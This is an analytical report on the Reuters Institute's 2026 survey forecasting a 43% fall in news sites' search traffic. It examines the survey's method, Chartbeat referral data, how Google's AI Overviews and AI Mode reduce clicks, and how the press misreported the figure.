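# The Reuters Institute's 2026 media trends report and the forecast of a 43% fall in search traffic

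## The report and how news sites depend on search

The Reuters Institute, part of the University of Oxford, published *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* on 12 January 2026 in its yearly series on where the news business is heading. Nic Newman, a senior research associate at the institute, wrote the report and surveyed 280 media leaders (editors, chief executives and heads of digital) in 51 countries and territories. Taken together, they expected visits from search engines to fall by 43% within three years. More broadly, Newman argues that news organisations face two pressures at once. Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, can summarise the news for people who might otherwise have visited a news site. Meanwhile, creators, who publish under their own names on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, are drawing audiences away from institutions.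 Only 38% of the media leaders were confident about the prospects for journalism in the year ahead, down 22 percentage points from four years earlier, although 53% were confident about their own companies.

The 43% fall is a forecast by people who run news companies. Newman also published a measurement from the analytics company Chartbeat, which found that Google search sent 33% fewer visits to about 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. He added that it was not clear how much of that drop came from AI.

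Why a news company should care so much about clicks from somebody else's website takes some explaining.

### From a query to an advertisement

A commuter in Leeds who hears that train drivers may strike next week might type "train strike dates" into Google Search. Google's crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages, have already visited and catalogued a huge number of sites, so Google can return results almost at once. The traditional results page is a ranked list of links, each with a headline and a line or two of text, plus some advertisements. If the commuter clicks on a link to a regional newspaper's article, the newspaper gains a referral, which is a visit that begins with a click on another site or app.

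The newspaper can now earn money from the visit in three ways. Advertisers pay it a small sum each time a reader's screen displays one of the ads on the page. The article may link to a shop that sells railcards and pays the newspaper a commission on each sale, called an affiliate sale. After the commuter has come back a few times, the newspaper may ask for a subscription. Digiday, a trade publication for media and marketing, names these three sources of income in *WTF is 'Google Zero'?* when it explains what publishers stand to lose.

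In a hypothetical example, an article with three advertisements, each earning $5 per thousand displays, makes $15 from 1,000 visits. If every visit came from search and search traffic fell by 43%, the article would make $8.55, but the reporter would cost the same.

*What is Google Zero*, from Tom's Guide, described the old arrangement as an exchange in which websites made the content, Google helped people find it, and publishers got visitors, advertising revenue and subscribers in return. Neither Google nor the publisher had to pay the other. Publishers built whole departments around this exchange. Search engine optimisation, or SEO, means shaping pages to rank well in search results. For example, an editor would put "train strike dates" in a headline because people search for those words, and would update the page whenever the union announced a new date.

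Ranking matters because of the click-through rate, the share of times a link is shown that end in a click on it. If Google shows the newspaper's link 1,000 times and 100 people click, the rate is 10%. The number of visits from search is then a simple product:

visits = times Google shows the link × click-through rate

Visits can therefore fall because fewer people search for the subject, Google shows the link less often, or fewer of the people who see the link click on it. An AI answer on the results page mainly lowers the click-through rate, so a newspaper can lose visits even if it keeps its position in the rankings.

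A zero-click search is one after which the user visits no website. Somebody who types "weather Leeds", for example, usually finds a forecast at the top of the results and closes the tab. Such searches were common well before AI summaries. Digiday cites figures from the analytics firm Similarweb that put the zero-click share of news-related queries at 56% when Google launched its AI summaries and at nearly 70% a year later.

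### Visits that do not start with a search

The survey question was only about search engines, so the 43% does not cover the other ways readers reach news sites, such as direct traffic and Google Discover. Direct traffic consists of visits that begin on the publisher's own site or app, or from a typed address or a bookmark. Google Discover is a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone app and on Android phones. Google's software infers readers' interests, so a Leeds United supporter may see a match report there without searching for it. Newman, in *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust*, an article about the report for the magazine InPublishing, called Discover the biggest source of traffic for many publishers in recent years. Chartbeat counts Discover separately from search, so a site's Google search visits and its total visits from Google can change quite differently.

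Chatbots, which are conversational AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity, are a newer route. The commuter could ask one "why are train drivers striking?" and get a few paragraphs in reply, with the sources behind a small citations button. A click on one of those sources is also a referral, but from the chatbot rather than a search engine.

A publisher's risk from a fall in search traffic depends heavily on its mix of these routes and on what it sells. According to the Reuters Institute, the media leaders who could see a path to long-term profit tended to run upmarket subscription titles with strong direct traffic, while companies that depend on advertising and print were worried. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) describes an extreme case outside news. The Planet D, a blog about travel, lost 90% of its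 traffic after Google introduced AI summaries, and then closed. The timing does not prove that the summaries caused the drop, but a site with few subscribers and a lot of practical advice is highly exposed to a loss of search traffic.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Most of the worry is about two Google products. An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. A search for "train strike dates" might produce a short paragraph giving the days and train companies affected, with links to a few of the pages that supplied the facts. According to Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the summaries appear when Google's systems determine that generative AI can be especially helpful. Users cannot switch them off, but after searching they can manually select a "Web" filter that leaves only text links.

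AI Mode is a separate search tab that answers in conversation. A commuter could write "I have to be in London by ten on Thursday and there's a strike, what are my options?", read the answer, and then ask about coaches. On phones, a user who expands an AI Overview can type a follow-up question and continue in AI Mode, with the original search carried over.

SISTRIX, a search data company, found that AI Overviews in Germany cut the click-through rate of the top ordinary result beneath them from 27% to 11%, as PPC Land reported in *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026). For every 1,000 times Google shows that link, it gets 110 visits instead of 270.

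Google began giving AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, after a trial among volunteers. In the announcement, *Generative AI in Search*, Google's head of search promised to keep "sending valuable traffic to publishers and creators" and wrote that links inside AI Overviews got more clicks than the same pages would have got as ordinary listings (Reid, 2024). That comparison covers only the few pages an overview links to. Reid gave no figure for the change in total clicks leaving the results page, which publishers as a group need to know.

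By the autumn of 2024, Google's AI Overviews had reached the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil, as well as the US, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expands AI Overviews to over 100 countries*. The expansion to over 100 countries came at the end of October 2024 and put the summaries within reach of more than a billion people. Most of the European Union got them later. On 26 March 2025 Google added Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, along with Switzerland. By 20 May 2025 the summaries were available in more than 200 countries and territories and more than 40 languages, according to *AI Overviews are now available in over 200 countries and territories* (Budaraju, 2025).

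AI Mode followed about a year behind. Google announced it on 5 March 2025 as an experiment, a date that comes from PPC Land's *Google expands AI Overviews and introduces experimental AI Mode* (2025), and opened it to all American users on 20 May, as Google's *AI in Search* records. British users got it on 28 July. On 7 October 2025 Google took it past 200 countries and territories, including many in Europe, and Budaraju (2025), in *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*, wrote that people were asking it questions nearly three times as long as traditional searches. (Newman's report, three months later, has AI Mode in 120 markets, which looks like an older count.)

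France was the last big market without either product until Google launched both there on 22 July 2026, as Lellouche (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews*, an article for the French technology site Numerama. Google has never explained the delay. PPC Land attributes it to France's strict rules on paying publishers for the use of their work and to the regulators who enforce them, which seems plausible but is an inference. When the media leaders answered the survey, French sites were therefore not yet losing clicks to AI Overviews on searches made in France.

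Both products are now available in nearly every large market where people use Google. In June 2026, the country list on Google's help page did not include mainland China. Mohan (2026) reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users worldwide in May 2026, and that the number of queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch.

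Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years, as Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Google credits its AI features with the growth, and the total probably includes many questions that people put to AI Mode. The number of traditional searches, which used to lead people to newspapers' pages, could still be flat or falling, so the overall growth doesn't rule out a decline in these searches as a reason publishers are losing visits.

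AI Overviews also don't appear on every search in the countries where they are available. The Reuters Institute reports them on about 10% of search results in the United States, and SISTRIX found them on roughly 20% of the German keywords it tracks. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because a keyword list counts rare and common queries equally unless they are weighted by search volume. Google has also largely kept the summaries away from hard news, perhaps because AI systems sometimes state false things with confidence. It has not done the same for weather, television listings and horoscopes, all of which many newspapers publish.

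### "Google Zero"

People in the industry call the end point they fear "Google Zero", a term that Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, coined in 2024. It began as a question, which Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, paraphrases as what would happen to businesses if their Google traffic went to zero. In the notes to a podcast episode, *Google Zero is here. Now what?*, Patel describes the web of the past two decades as Google's platform, on which everyone else has merely lived.

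The term "Google Zero" has since taken on a looser meaning. *Publishers race against Google Zero doomsday clock* (Axios, 2025) defines it as a world in which Google no longer sends publishers "meaningful" traffic, so a publisher could reach that point while still getting many visits from Google.

Newman does not think the media leaders were forecasting Google Zero. The report calls their forecast "not quite 'Google Zero' but a substantial impact none the less", and a 43% fall would still leave 57 of every 100 search visits. Spread evenly over three years, the fall is about 17% a year. That is roughly half the pace Chartbeat had just measured, although the media leaders were answering for their own companies and not for Chartbeat's sample of sites. Around a fifth of respondents expected their company to lose more than 75% of its search traffic, and the looser sense of Google Zero may fit their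 forecasts well enough.

Digiday's *Media Briefing* gives several reasons to expect that search traffic won't fall to zero: many searches still produce no AI Overview, news is better protected than other subjects, results still include ordinary links, and Google needs to keep the system of sites and searches alive because it earns most of its money from search advertising. The advertising argument is the weakest of these, because Google can earn money from searches without sending people to news sites. In February 2026, it introduced a format for shopping advertisements inside AI Mode.

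## How the survey arrived at 43%

The 43% is the average answer to one question in an invitation-only online survey that ran from 18 November to 20 December 2025. The Reuters Institute invited people in senior editorial, commercial or product jobs at publishing companies who had some responsibility for digital or wider media strategy, and 280 of them completed the questionnaire. The published methodology doesn't give the number of invitations, so nobody outside the institute can work out the response rate or whether executives who worried about search were more likely to reply.

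### Who answered

The 280 respondents included 64 editors-in-chief, 64 chief executives or managing directors, and 51 heads of digital or innovation. The other 101 held other senior posts. Just over half (52%) worked for organisations with a print background, 22% for digital-born brands, 19% for broadcasters, and 7% for news agencies and other media.

People in these jobs usually see their company's traffic figures and have a say in its budget, so their expectations are useful. But future search traffic depends heavily on what Google does next with its results page, and they know little more about that than anyone else outside Google.

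The sample was less global than its count of 51 countries and territories suggests. It averaged between five and six people per country, and most respondents came from the US, the UK and the rest of Europe. Kenya, Uruguay and Vietnam each had at least one respondent, but probably not many more.

### The slider question

In Question 5, the media leaders predicted "how traffic from search engines might have changed in three years time" by dragging a handle along a scale from +100% (a doubling of traffic) to −100% (the loss of all of it). Of the 280 respondents, 268 answered.

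In the transcript of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*, Newman described the 43% fall as what respondents expected "on average", with "quite a lot of variation" around it. The average is presumably the arithmetic mean of the 268 answers.

Very different sets of answers can have the same mean. In an invented example, ten media leaders answer −10%, −15%, −25%, −30%, −35%, −40%, −45%, −50%, −85% and −95%. The mean is −43%, although nobody chose that figure. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is −37.5%. Ten answers between −40% and −46% could also have a mean of −43%, but that mean would describe a view the leaders shared.

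The real answers varied widely, as the invented ones did. A fifth of respondents expected to lose more than 75% of their search traffic, while a few expected to lose less than 20%. Newman suggested that the lower estimates may have come from publishers that already had strong relationships with their readers.

The most pessimistic respondents raised the average considerably. If a fifth of respondents each expected a fall of at least 75%, they account for at least 15 of the 43 points (0.2 × 75), leaving at most 28 for everyone else. The other four-fifths therefore expected an average fall of about 35% at most (28 ÷ 0.8). Most respondents probably expected a somewhat smaller fall than 43%.

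The average also counts every respondent equally, whatever the size of their company. If one publisher gets 90 million search visits a year and expects to lose 20% of them, and another gets 10 million and expects to lose 80%, their average forecast is a 50% fall. Together, though, they expect to lose 26 million of their 100 million visits, or 26%. The 43% is therefore not an estimate of the fall in total search traffic to news sites.

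The yearly rate of about 17% is higher than 43 divided by three, which is about 14%, because each year's loss comes out of a smaller total. The correct rate, r, is the one that leaves 57% of the traffic after three years:

(1 − r)³ = 0.57, so r = 1 − 0.57^(1/3) ≈ 0.17

At that rate, a site with 100,000 search visits a month would have about 83,000 after one year, 69,000 after two and 57,000 after three. By the same calculation, a 20% fall over three years is about 7% a year, and a 75% fall is about 37% a year. But respondents estimated only the end point, so some may have had a steady decline in mind and others a sudden drop.

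### Expectations, plans and predictions

Newman's report contains three sorts of statement about the future, and readers should not give them all the same weight.

The 43% is media leaders' guess about how far their search traffic would fall, largely as a result of other companies' decisions. They were also guessing about the impact of agentic tools, AI systems that carry out tasks such as gathering news for a user, on the industry, which 75% of respondents thought would be large or very large.

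Respondents partly control whether their own plans succeed. For example, 76% say they will try to get their staff to behave more like creators. Such plans can still fail for lack of money or interest, but an editor knows more about the newsroom's intentions than about Google's.

Newman's own predictions mostly appear at the ends of chapters, under headings such as "What might happen this year". He predicts, for example, that a sitting national leader may start a podcast or a YouTube show, and that more media companies will merge. These predictions are based on one experienced observer's judgement rather than on survey percentages. Newman warns in the acknowledgements that there is "a significant element of speculation, particularly around specifics".

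The Reuters Institute report gives many of the publishers' plans as net scores, meaning the percentage of respondents who say "more" minus the percentage who say "less". YouTube's score for planned effort was +74. That could mean that 74% planned more effort, nobody planned less and 26% planned no change, or that 87% planned more and 13% planned less.

The score measures how widely publishers share an intention, not how much they will spend. A newspaper that hires one video editor counts as much as one that builds a studio. The −25 for traditional Google SEO means that publishers planning to do less outnumbered those planning to do more by 25 percentage points, not that publishers will cut their SEO budgets by a quarter.

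### Reasons for caution

The Reuters Institute says its respondents are "not a representative sample", so the 43% has no meaningful margin of error. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes guidance from AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, that reporting a margin of error for an "opt-in or self-identified sample" is misleading. The institute instead chose whom to invite, but the same reasoning applies. A margin of error measures chance variation from random sampling, which this survey did not use. The institute did not report one, and Newman often uses looser wording, such as "more than 40%" or "almost halve".

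Newman treats the answers as forecasts for the respondents' own companies, and writes of "their company's search traffic". But the question as printed mentions no company, so an editor could reasonably have answered for the whole industry. The same people were much more confident about their own businesses than about journalism. If some of them answered for the industry, the average may be more pessimistic than the forecasts they would have made for their own sites.

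The slider's starting position may also have affected the result. The designer of a web survey decides where the handle sits when the question appears, and *Where Should I Start?*, a study of default values for sliders, treats the effect of that choice as poorly understood. In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) ran experiments within two surveys of students at the University of Trento, with 6,343 and 4,124 participants, and found that the starting position affected the answers. The note beneath the Reuters Institute's chart gives the ends of the scale but not the starting point. If the handle began at zero and some people didn't drag it as far as they otherwise would have, the 43% is too small. The published material doesn't show whether this happened.

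Respondents may have been projecting a bad year into the future. Chartbeat's figures show that Google search visits fell by a third in the year to November 2025, when the survey opened. On 11 December, with nine days of the survey left, Google began a core update, a broad revision of its ranking software. PPC Land's *Media leaders expect 43% more traffic losses as AI reshapes journalism* includes an account from the operator of four news sites whose Google Discover traffic fell from over 100,000 clicks a day to none.

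The 33% fall can't fully explain the forecast. Repeated for three years, it would remove 70% of search visits, far more than the average respondent expected. The Reuters Institute's *Trends and Predictions 2025* (2025) also found that 74% of publishers were worried about losing search referrals before the large drop, when Chartbeat's total was still stable.

Newspaper executives gave a gloomier forecast in August 2026, when the Lenfest Institute for Journalism and Blue Engine Collaborative asked them about the next 12 months. According to the Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026), about two-thirds expected search referrals to fall by 25% or more, and none expected growth. The comparable figure in Newman's survey was a fall of 17% a year. The two polls differ in their samples, dates and time spans, so it is hard to say what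 explains the gap. David Grant, who wrote up the newer poll, thought the executives might be "overly pessimistic".

### Google's support

The Reuters Institute published Newman's report with support from the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for working with news organisations, according to a statement at the end of the report. The institute's funding page lists a turnover of about £3.9 million for the academic year 2024–25 and shows the Google News Initiative as the only funder that gave more than £1 million, which is over a quarter of the total. YouTube, which Google owns, gave another £200,000 to £500,000. The institute's core funder is the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the only funder with a role in its governance.

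The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Project* page says that a Google News Initiative grant funds the research programme that includes the trends reports. The institute's *Google News Initiative, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support* reports a $2.07 million extension that runs to August 2026 and also supports its large annual survey of news audiences. The extension therefore covers the weeks in which the media leaders answered question 5. Google, by far publishers' biggest source of search visits, was helping to pay for research into how much search traffic publishers expected to lose.

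The 43% figure is hard to see as a favour to Google, since a sponsor putting pressure on the institute would presumably have wanted a smaller number or less prominence for it. Newman's caution about how much of the measured fall came from AI Overviews does suit the company, but it was justified whoever was paying, because Chartbeat counts visits and not their causes. Google renewed the grant after the report came out, and the Reuters Institute's *Google, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support* gives a value of $2.16 million for the extension to August 2027. Google could still have a subtler influence, for example on which questions the institute chooses to ask.

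The respondents also have an interest in the forecast, because many publishers want Google to pay for their work and a prediction of heavy losses helps their case. But one answer has little effect on an average of 268, so exaggerating it would be a weak way to lobby.

### The figure in the press

Some accounts reported the number accurately. Search Engine Journal attributed the expectation to publishers in *Survey*. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations wrote in *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* that media managers "fear" the fall, and gave Chartbeat's measurements separately.

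Some coverage presented the opinion as firmer than it was. In the Business Today article *Google search traffic set to drop 40% as AI summaries squeeze publishers*, Panda (2026) wrote that search traffic "is projected to fall by 40%" according to the institute's "data", which were the guesses of 268 people. Panda also reported that more than 33% of news websites had lost Google traffic, whereas Chartbeat had found a 33% fall in the combined traffic of all the sites it counted. Finally, Panda presented video's net score of +79 as a 79-point increase in planned investment.

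The 43% forecast covered only search traffic, but PPC Land wrote that media leaders expected to lose "nearly half their remaining traffic". In the Lenfest poll, two-thirds of the newspaper executives said that Google search supplied a third or less of their traffic. If a newspaper got exactly a third of its visits from search, a 43% fall in search visits would cut its total visits by about 14%. PPC Land also wrote that the survey "confirms" that the decline shows no sign of reversing, but a survey of expectations cannot confirm that.

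*Reuters Institute report highlights growing AI impact on global journalism* (2026), an article in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, uses the phrase "industry forecast from the Reuters Institute", which leaves it unclear whose forecast it is. The institute is partly responsible for the confusion because it put "predictions" in the title of its report, *Journalism and technology trends and predictions 2026*, and the abstract in Oxford's archive calls the whole report a "predictions report" before stating what publishers expect.

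Newman's report also includes a measured fall of 43%, which is easy to confuse with the forecast. Chartbeat found that visits to news sites from Facebook had fallen by that much over the previous three years.

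## What the traffic data showed up to November 2025

Chartbeat sells publishers software that tracks their readers. For Newman's report, it added up the traffic of 2,576 news sites: 797 in the US, 1,031 in Europe and 748 elsewhere. Like the media leaders surveyed, these sites are not a random sample. Unlike the survey's average, Chartbeat's total gives more weight to large sites. A national newspaper with 100 million page views a month counts a hundred times as much as a local site with one million.

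### How Chartbeat counts a referral

A publisher puts Chartbeat's script on each of its pages. When a page loads, the script reads the referrer, which is the address of the page the reader came from, as Chartbeat's *Tracking visitors referred by web push notifications* explains. Chartbeat files the page view under search if the referrer is a search engine such as Google or Bing, under social if it is a platform such as Facebook or Reddit, and under links if it is any other site. According to Chartbeat's glossary, a page view with no referrer counts as direct traffic if it is of a homepage or section page. If it is of an article, Chartbeat assumes that the reader came from an email, an app or an instant message, because hardly anyone types out an article's long address.

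Chartbeat counts page views rather than people. If a reader finds a newspaper article through Google and then clicks on two more stories on the same site, Chartbeat records one page view from search and two "internal" ones. If the newspaper loses that reader, it loses three page views, but only one of them appears in the search figures.

Google Search includes clicks on Top Stories, the box of articles that Google shows for news-related queries, according to Chartbeat's *Tips from the Chartcorps*. It excludes Google News, which is a separate service.

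Google Discover traffic is harder to count. Google (2021) announced that Discover clicks in its Chrome browser would carry the same referrer as clicks on search results, the plain google.com address. Chartbeat's head of data science, Bonnie Ray, at first thought that nobody could reliably tell the two apart, according to Chartbeat's *Google Discover now available in the Real-Time Dashboard*. Her team eventually began estimating Discover traffic from the referrer combined with the reader's browser and operating system. Chartbeat introduced this estimate in March 2023 and did not apply it to older traffic, according to its *Introducing the Google Discover Referrer* (2023). That is probably why the longer of Newman's two comparisons starts in May 2023.

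### The falls from Google, Facebook and X

Newman's report compares November 2025 with November 2024 and with May 2023.

| Source of visits | Worldwide, since Nov 2024 | Worldwide, since May 2023 | US, since Nov 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | −33% | −21% | −38% |
| Google Discover | −21% | −18% | −29% |
| Facebook | +9% | −43% | +23% |
| X | +15% | −46% | +29% |

In the US, traffic from Google Search and from Google Discover each fell 22% from May 2023. Europe's search traffic fell 17% both in the last year and since May 2023, and its visits from X fell 22% in the last year while they grew elsewhere. Worldwide, referrals of all kinds fell 24% from May 2023. In *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, an article for the trade site Press Gazette, Tobitt (2026) takes "all" referrals to mean all visits from outside the publisher's own site.

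In early versions of the report, the Reuters Institute swapped the sample-size notes beneath the worldwide and American charts, so the chart based on 2,576 sites was labelled as covering 797, and vice versa. The correction changed only those notes.

Chartbeat's split between Google Search and Discover is an estimate, so some visits must be counted under the wrong one, but such errors don't affect the combined total. PPC Land reports that Discover accounts for 13% of news sites' referrals in the new data and Google Search for 7.3%. Discover traffic had fallen 21% in a year and Search traffic 33%, so the year-earlier figures in the same units were about 16.5 and 10.9 (13 ÷ 0.79 and 7.3 ÷ 0.67). Combined visits from the two therefore fell by about 26%, from 27.4 to 20.3.

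Traffic from Facebook and X fell earlier. By the same sort of calculation, Facebook sent 48% fewer visits in November 2024 than in May 2023, and X sent 53% fewer. Both then recovered a little. Tobitt (2025), in *Publisher traffic sources*, used Chartbeat data on 565 American and British news sites to trace the decline further back. Facebook sent these sites 1.5 billion visits in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and 368.6 million in December 2024. In January 2025 its owner, Meta, began showing political content again to users who wanted it, and by July monthly visits had risen to 474.6 million.

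This history may have influenced the survey. An editor whose site had lost half its Facebook visits in eighteen months because of Facebook's decisions had little reason to think a 43% fall in traffic from Google was far-fetched.

### Was November 2024 a fair starting point?

Search traffic can be down 33% over one year and only 21% over two and a half years if it rose in between. Set May 2023 at 100. Worldwide, November 2025 then stands at 79. That is 67% of the November 2024 level, so November 2024 must have stood at 79 ÷ 0.67, or about 118. The same division for the other regions gives:

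| Google Search visits | May 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 100 | 118 | 79 |
| US | 100 | 126 | 78 |
| Europe | 100 | 100 | 83 |

The middle column is arithmetic on published percentages, and because those are whole numbers the worldwide 118 could be anything from 116 to 120.

The US presidential election took place in November 2024. People read more news around elections, and Axios' *Historic election drove news engagement bump in 2024* (2025) attributes a rise in news engagement that year to the election. The regional pattern is consistent with this, because search traffic exceeded its earlier level by the most in the US and did not exceed it in Europe. If the election inflated traffic in the starting month, part of the 33% fall is a return to normal.

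Chartbeat makes a version of this argument about total page views, but not about search. Its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that average weekly page views across its network fell from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. The company considers this 6% drop within the normal range after a year in which more than a billion people voted. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* calls search the one channel that is "actually broken", while the others have held roughly steady. When Newman discussed the 33% figure on the Reuters Institute's podcast, he named AI Overviews, AI Mode and changes to Google's core algorithm as possible causes and did not mention the election.

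The election probably explains little of the fall. Page views of election articles peaked at 414 million on the day after the vote and dropped 65% the next day, according to Chartbeat's *What we learned from a year’s worth of election data* (2024). The network averaged about 1.09 billion page views a day that year, so even if all 414 million were extra, that day added only about 1.3% to a normal month. Search may have brought in more than its usual share of those readers, and there were other busy days, but 1.3% is far smaller than the 18% fall.

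A comparison that leaves out the election month gives almost the same result. Chartbeat later found that page views from Google Search fell 34% from December 2024 to December 2025. Digiday's *News publishers didn’t sustain a traffic bump in the 2024 presidential election* (2024) reported that publishers had lost the extra election readers by December 2024. However, Google's core update in December 2025 may have reduced that month's page views, and the December data also cover more than news sites.

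*US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) reported figures from Define Media Group, which manages search for large American publishers. At 15 of its leading national and local brands, web search was sending 2% more visits to breaking news by early 2026 than in November 2024. Search visits to how-tos, explainers, product reviews and similar evergreen articles were down 40%. If the overall fall had been due to unusually high traffic during the November 2024 election, breaking news should have lost the most. Fifteen brands is a small sample, but this is the best evidence on whether the election explains the fall.

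Search clicks to Define's wider group of 64 publishers fell 16% in the second quarter of 2024 and did not recover, even in the election quarter. Chartbeat's American sites, by contrast, were well above their May 2023 level in November 2024. This difference may be entirely due to the two groups containing different sites.

The election probably explains only a small part of the 33% fall. The starting month still matters, because search traffic was high in late 2024, whatever the reason. From May 2023, the worldwide fall averages about 9% a year (0.79^(1/2.5) ≈ 0.91). Three more years at that rate would reduce search visits by about 25%. The media leaders forecast a 43% fall over three years, or about 17% a year, which is nearly twice as steep.

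The 9% figure is an unreliable guide to future traffic because it averages a rise and a steep fall. It also compares a May with a November, so seasonal habits may affect it. Chartbeat reports that the decline came especially after mid-2025, which supports pessimistic forecasts more strongly than the long-term average does.

### What "search share" is a share of

In August 2025, Press Gazette carried three different figures for the share of news sites' traffic that came from search: 19%, 8% and 32%, all from Chartbeat data. NewzDash, a company that analyses publishers' Google traffic, added a fourth in December.

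| Share | What counts as search | Share of what | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | All search engines, plus Discover | All traffic | 565 in the US and UK |
| 8% | Google Search | All traffic | Almost 2,000 worldwide |
| 32% | Google Search | Traffic from Google | Almost 2,000 worldwide |
| 27% | Google Search | Traffic from Google | Over 400 publishers worldwide |

The 19% figure comes from Tobitt's article on the 565 sites. Its "all traffic" includes clicks from one page of a site to another, which made up 39% of the total. The article reported search traffic as steady. This was true of search and Discover combined, but the combined figure doesn't show that traffic shifted from one to the other.

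Buttle (2025), in *Why publishers should worry about growing reliance on Google Discover*, reported that Google supplied 25% of all traffic, with 17 points from Discover and 8 from Search. Search therefore made up 32% of Google traffic. Without internal clicks, Search's share would be roughly 13% of visits from outside. PPC Land's 7.3% "of total referrals" is most likely also a share of all page views, since it is so close to Buttle's 8%.

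Piano, another analytics company, now counts most Discover visits as Google Search traffic in publishers' dashboards because it can no longer identify them reliably. A publisher that switched from Chartbeat to Piano could therefore see its reported search traffic jump even if its readership hadn't grown.

NewzDash data reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (2025) show that web search's share of the visits Google sends to publishers fell from 51% in 2023 to 27% in late 2025, while Discover's rose from 37% to almost 68%. Search's share can fall that far without any loss of search visits. For example, a publisher might have received 1,000 visits from Google in 2023, including 511 from search and 370 from Discover. If search stayed at 511 and Discover grew to about 1,260, search's share would drop to 27%.

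Chartbeat's count of visits from Google search fell 21% from May 2023 to November 2025, but PPC Land reported that publishers had lost half their Google search traffic in two years. MediaPost's *Google Search Traffic Shifts To Discover Mobile* made a larger error, turning the 51% share for 2023 into a 51% fall during that year.

The mistake matters when someone adds the forecast to the earlier decline, as PPC Land did when it wrote of an "additional 43%" decline. If search traffic had already fallen to 27/51 (about 53%) of its 2023 level, a further 43% loss would leave publishers with about 30% of their 2023 search traffic. If it had fallen to 79%, as in Chartbeat's data, the same loss would leave them with 45%.

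## How an AI answer replaces a click

Chartbeat's software counts readers who reach a news site. It doesn't record people who read an AI answer on Google's results page and go no further, so traffic data alone can't show how many visits those answers replace. Researchers have also studied what people do on the results page, and two teams published randomised experiments in 2026.

### From the query to the answer

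If the commuter in Leeds types "how do I get a refund for a cancelled train", Google first has to decide whether to write a summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it does so where generative AI "adds additional benefit" to ordinary search and where its systems have high confidence in the answer. Google holds summaries back on topics that are sensitive, dangerous or changing fast, but it doesn't publish the criteria.

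If the query qualifies, a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes a short answer using pages that the search engine retrieves, as well as what it learned in training. Google links to some of those pages as sources. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in the United States in March and April 2026 and found a median of eight links per overview. The most cited sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram, followed by USA Today with 2.8% of all citations.

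Ranking well doesn't guarantee a newspaper a link in the AI summary. Liu (2026) found in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that when a site ranked in the top ten ordinary results, the summary on the same page cited it 44% of the time. Conversely, nearly 30% of the domains that Xu and colleagues found in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results.

Xu and colleagues also used an AI model to break the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the pages cited for it. About 11% lacked proper support, which a user who never clicks is unlikely to notice. Most of these claims were missing from the cited pages, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. One summary described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, when the sources reported a flight around it without entering orbit.

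After reading the refund answer, the commuter can stop, click one of its sources, scroll down to an ordinary result, or search again. A newspaper gets a visit only if the commuter clicks its link, in the summary or below it. The layout makes stopping easy. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Google showed desktop users up to three sources beside the summary and put the rest behind a button. On a phone, Google might show no sources until the user tapped "Show more".

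AI Mode leaves even less room for an ordinary click. Google said at launch that it breaks a question into subtopics, runs many searches at once and combines the results into one answer with links. There is no traditional ranked list underneath. Follow-up questions stay in the same conversation, whereas in traditional search each one would bring up a new page of results and give another newspaper a chance of a click.

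Semrush, a search-data company, found that 92–94% of AI Mode sessions end without a click to an outside website, according to TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026*. Google announced in May 2026 that it would combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience, so the distinction may not last.

### Which searches get a summary

In January 2026, Newman's report put the share of American search results with AI Overviews at about 10%. By July, Similarweb found them on about 43% of searches and Semrush on about 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

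The 10% figure was probably too low for everyday searching even in January. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the searches of several hundred American desktop users in January and February and found that 42% triggered a summary. Xu and colleagues got summaries for only 13.7% of queries in March and April, but they ran 55,393 queries from Google's public list of trending searches. About half were about sport, and three-quarters were no more than three words long. Different samples therefore explain some of the gap between 10% and 43%, but not all of it, because Similarweb's own figure was about 15% a year earlier.

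The wording of a query strongly affects whether a search produces an AI summary. In Xu and colleagues' data, 64.7% of questions produced one, compared with 9.5% of other queries. The rate was 84% for questions beginning with "how" and 48% for those beginning with "who". A newspaper's guide to train refunds is therefore much more exposed to losing clicks than its report on strike talks, which people might find by typing the name of a union.

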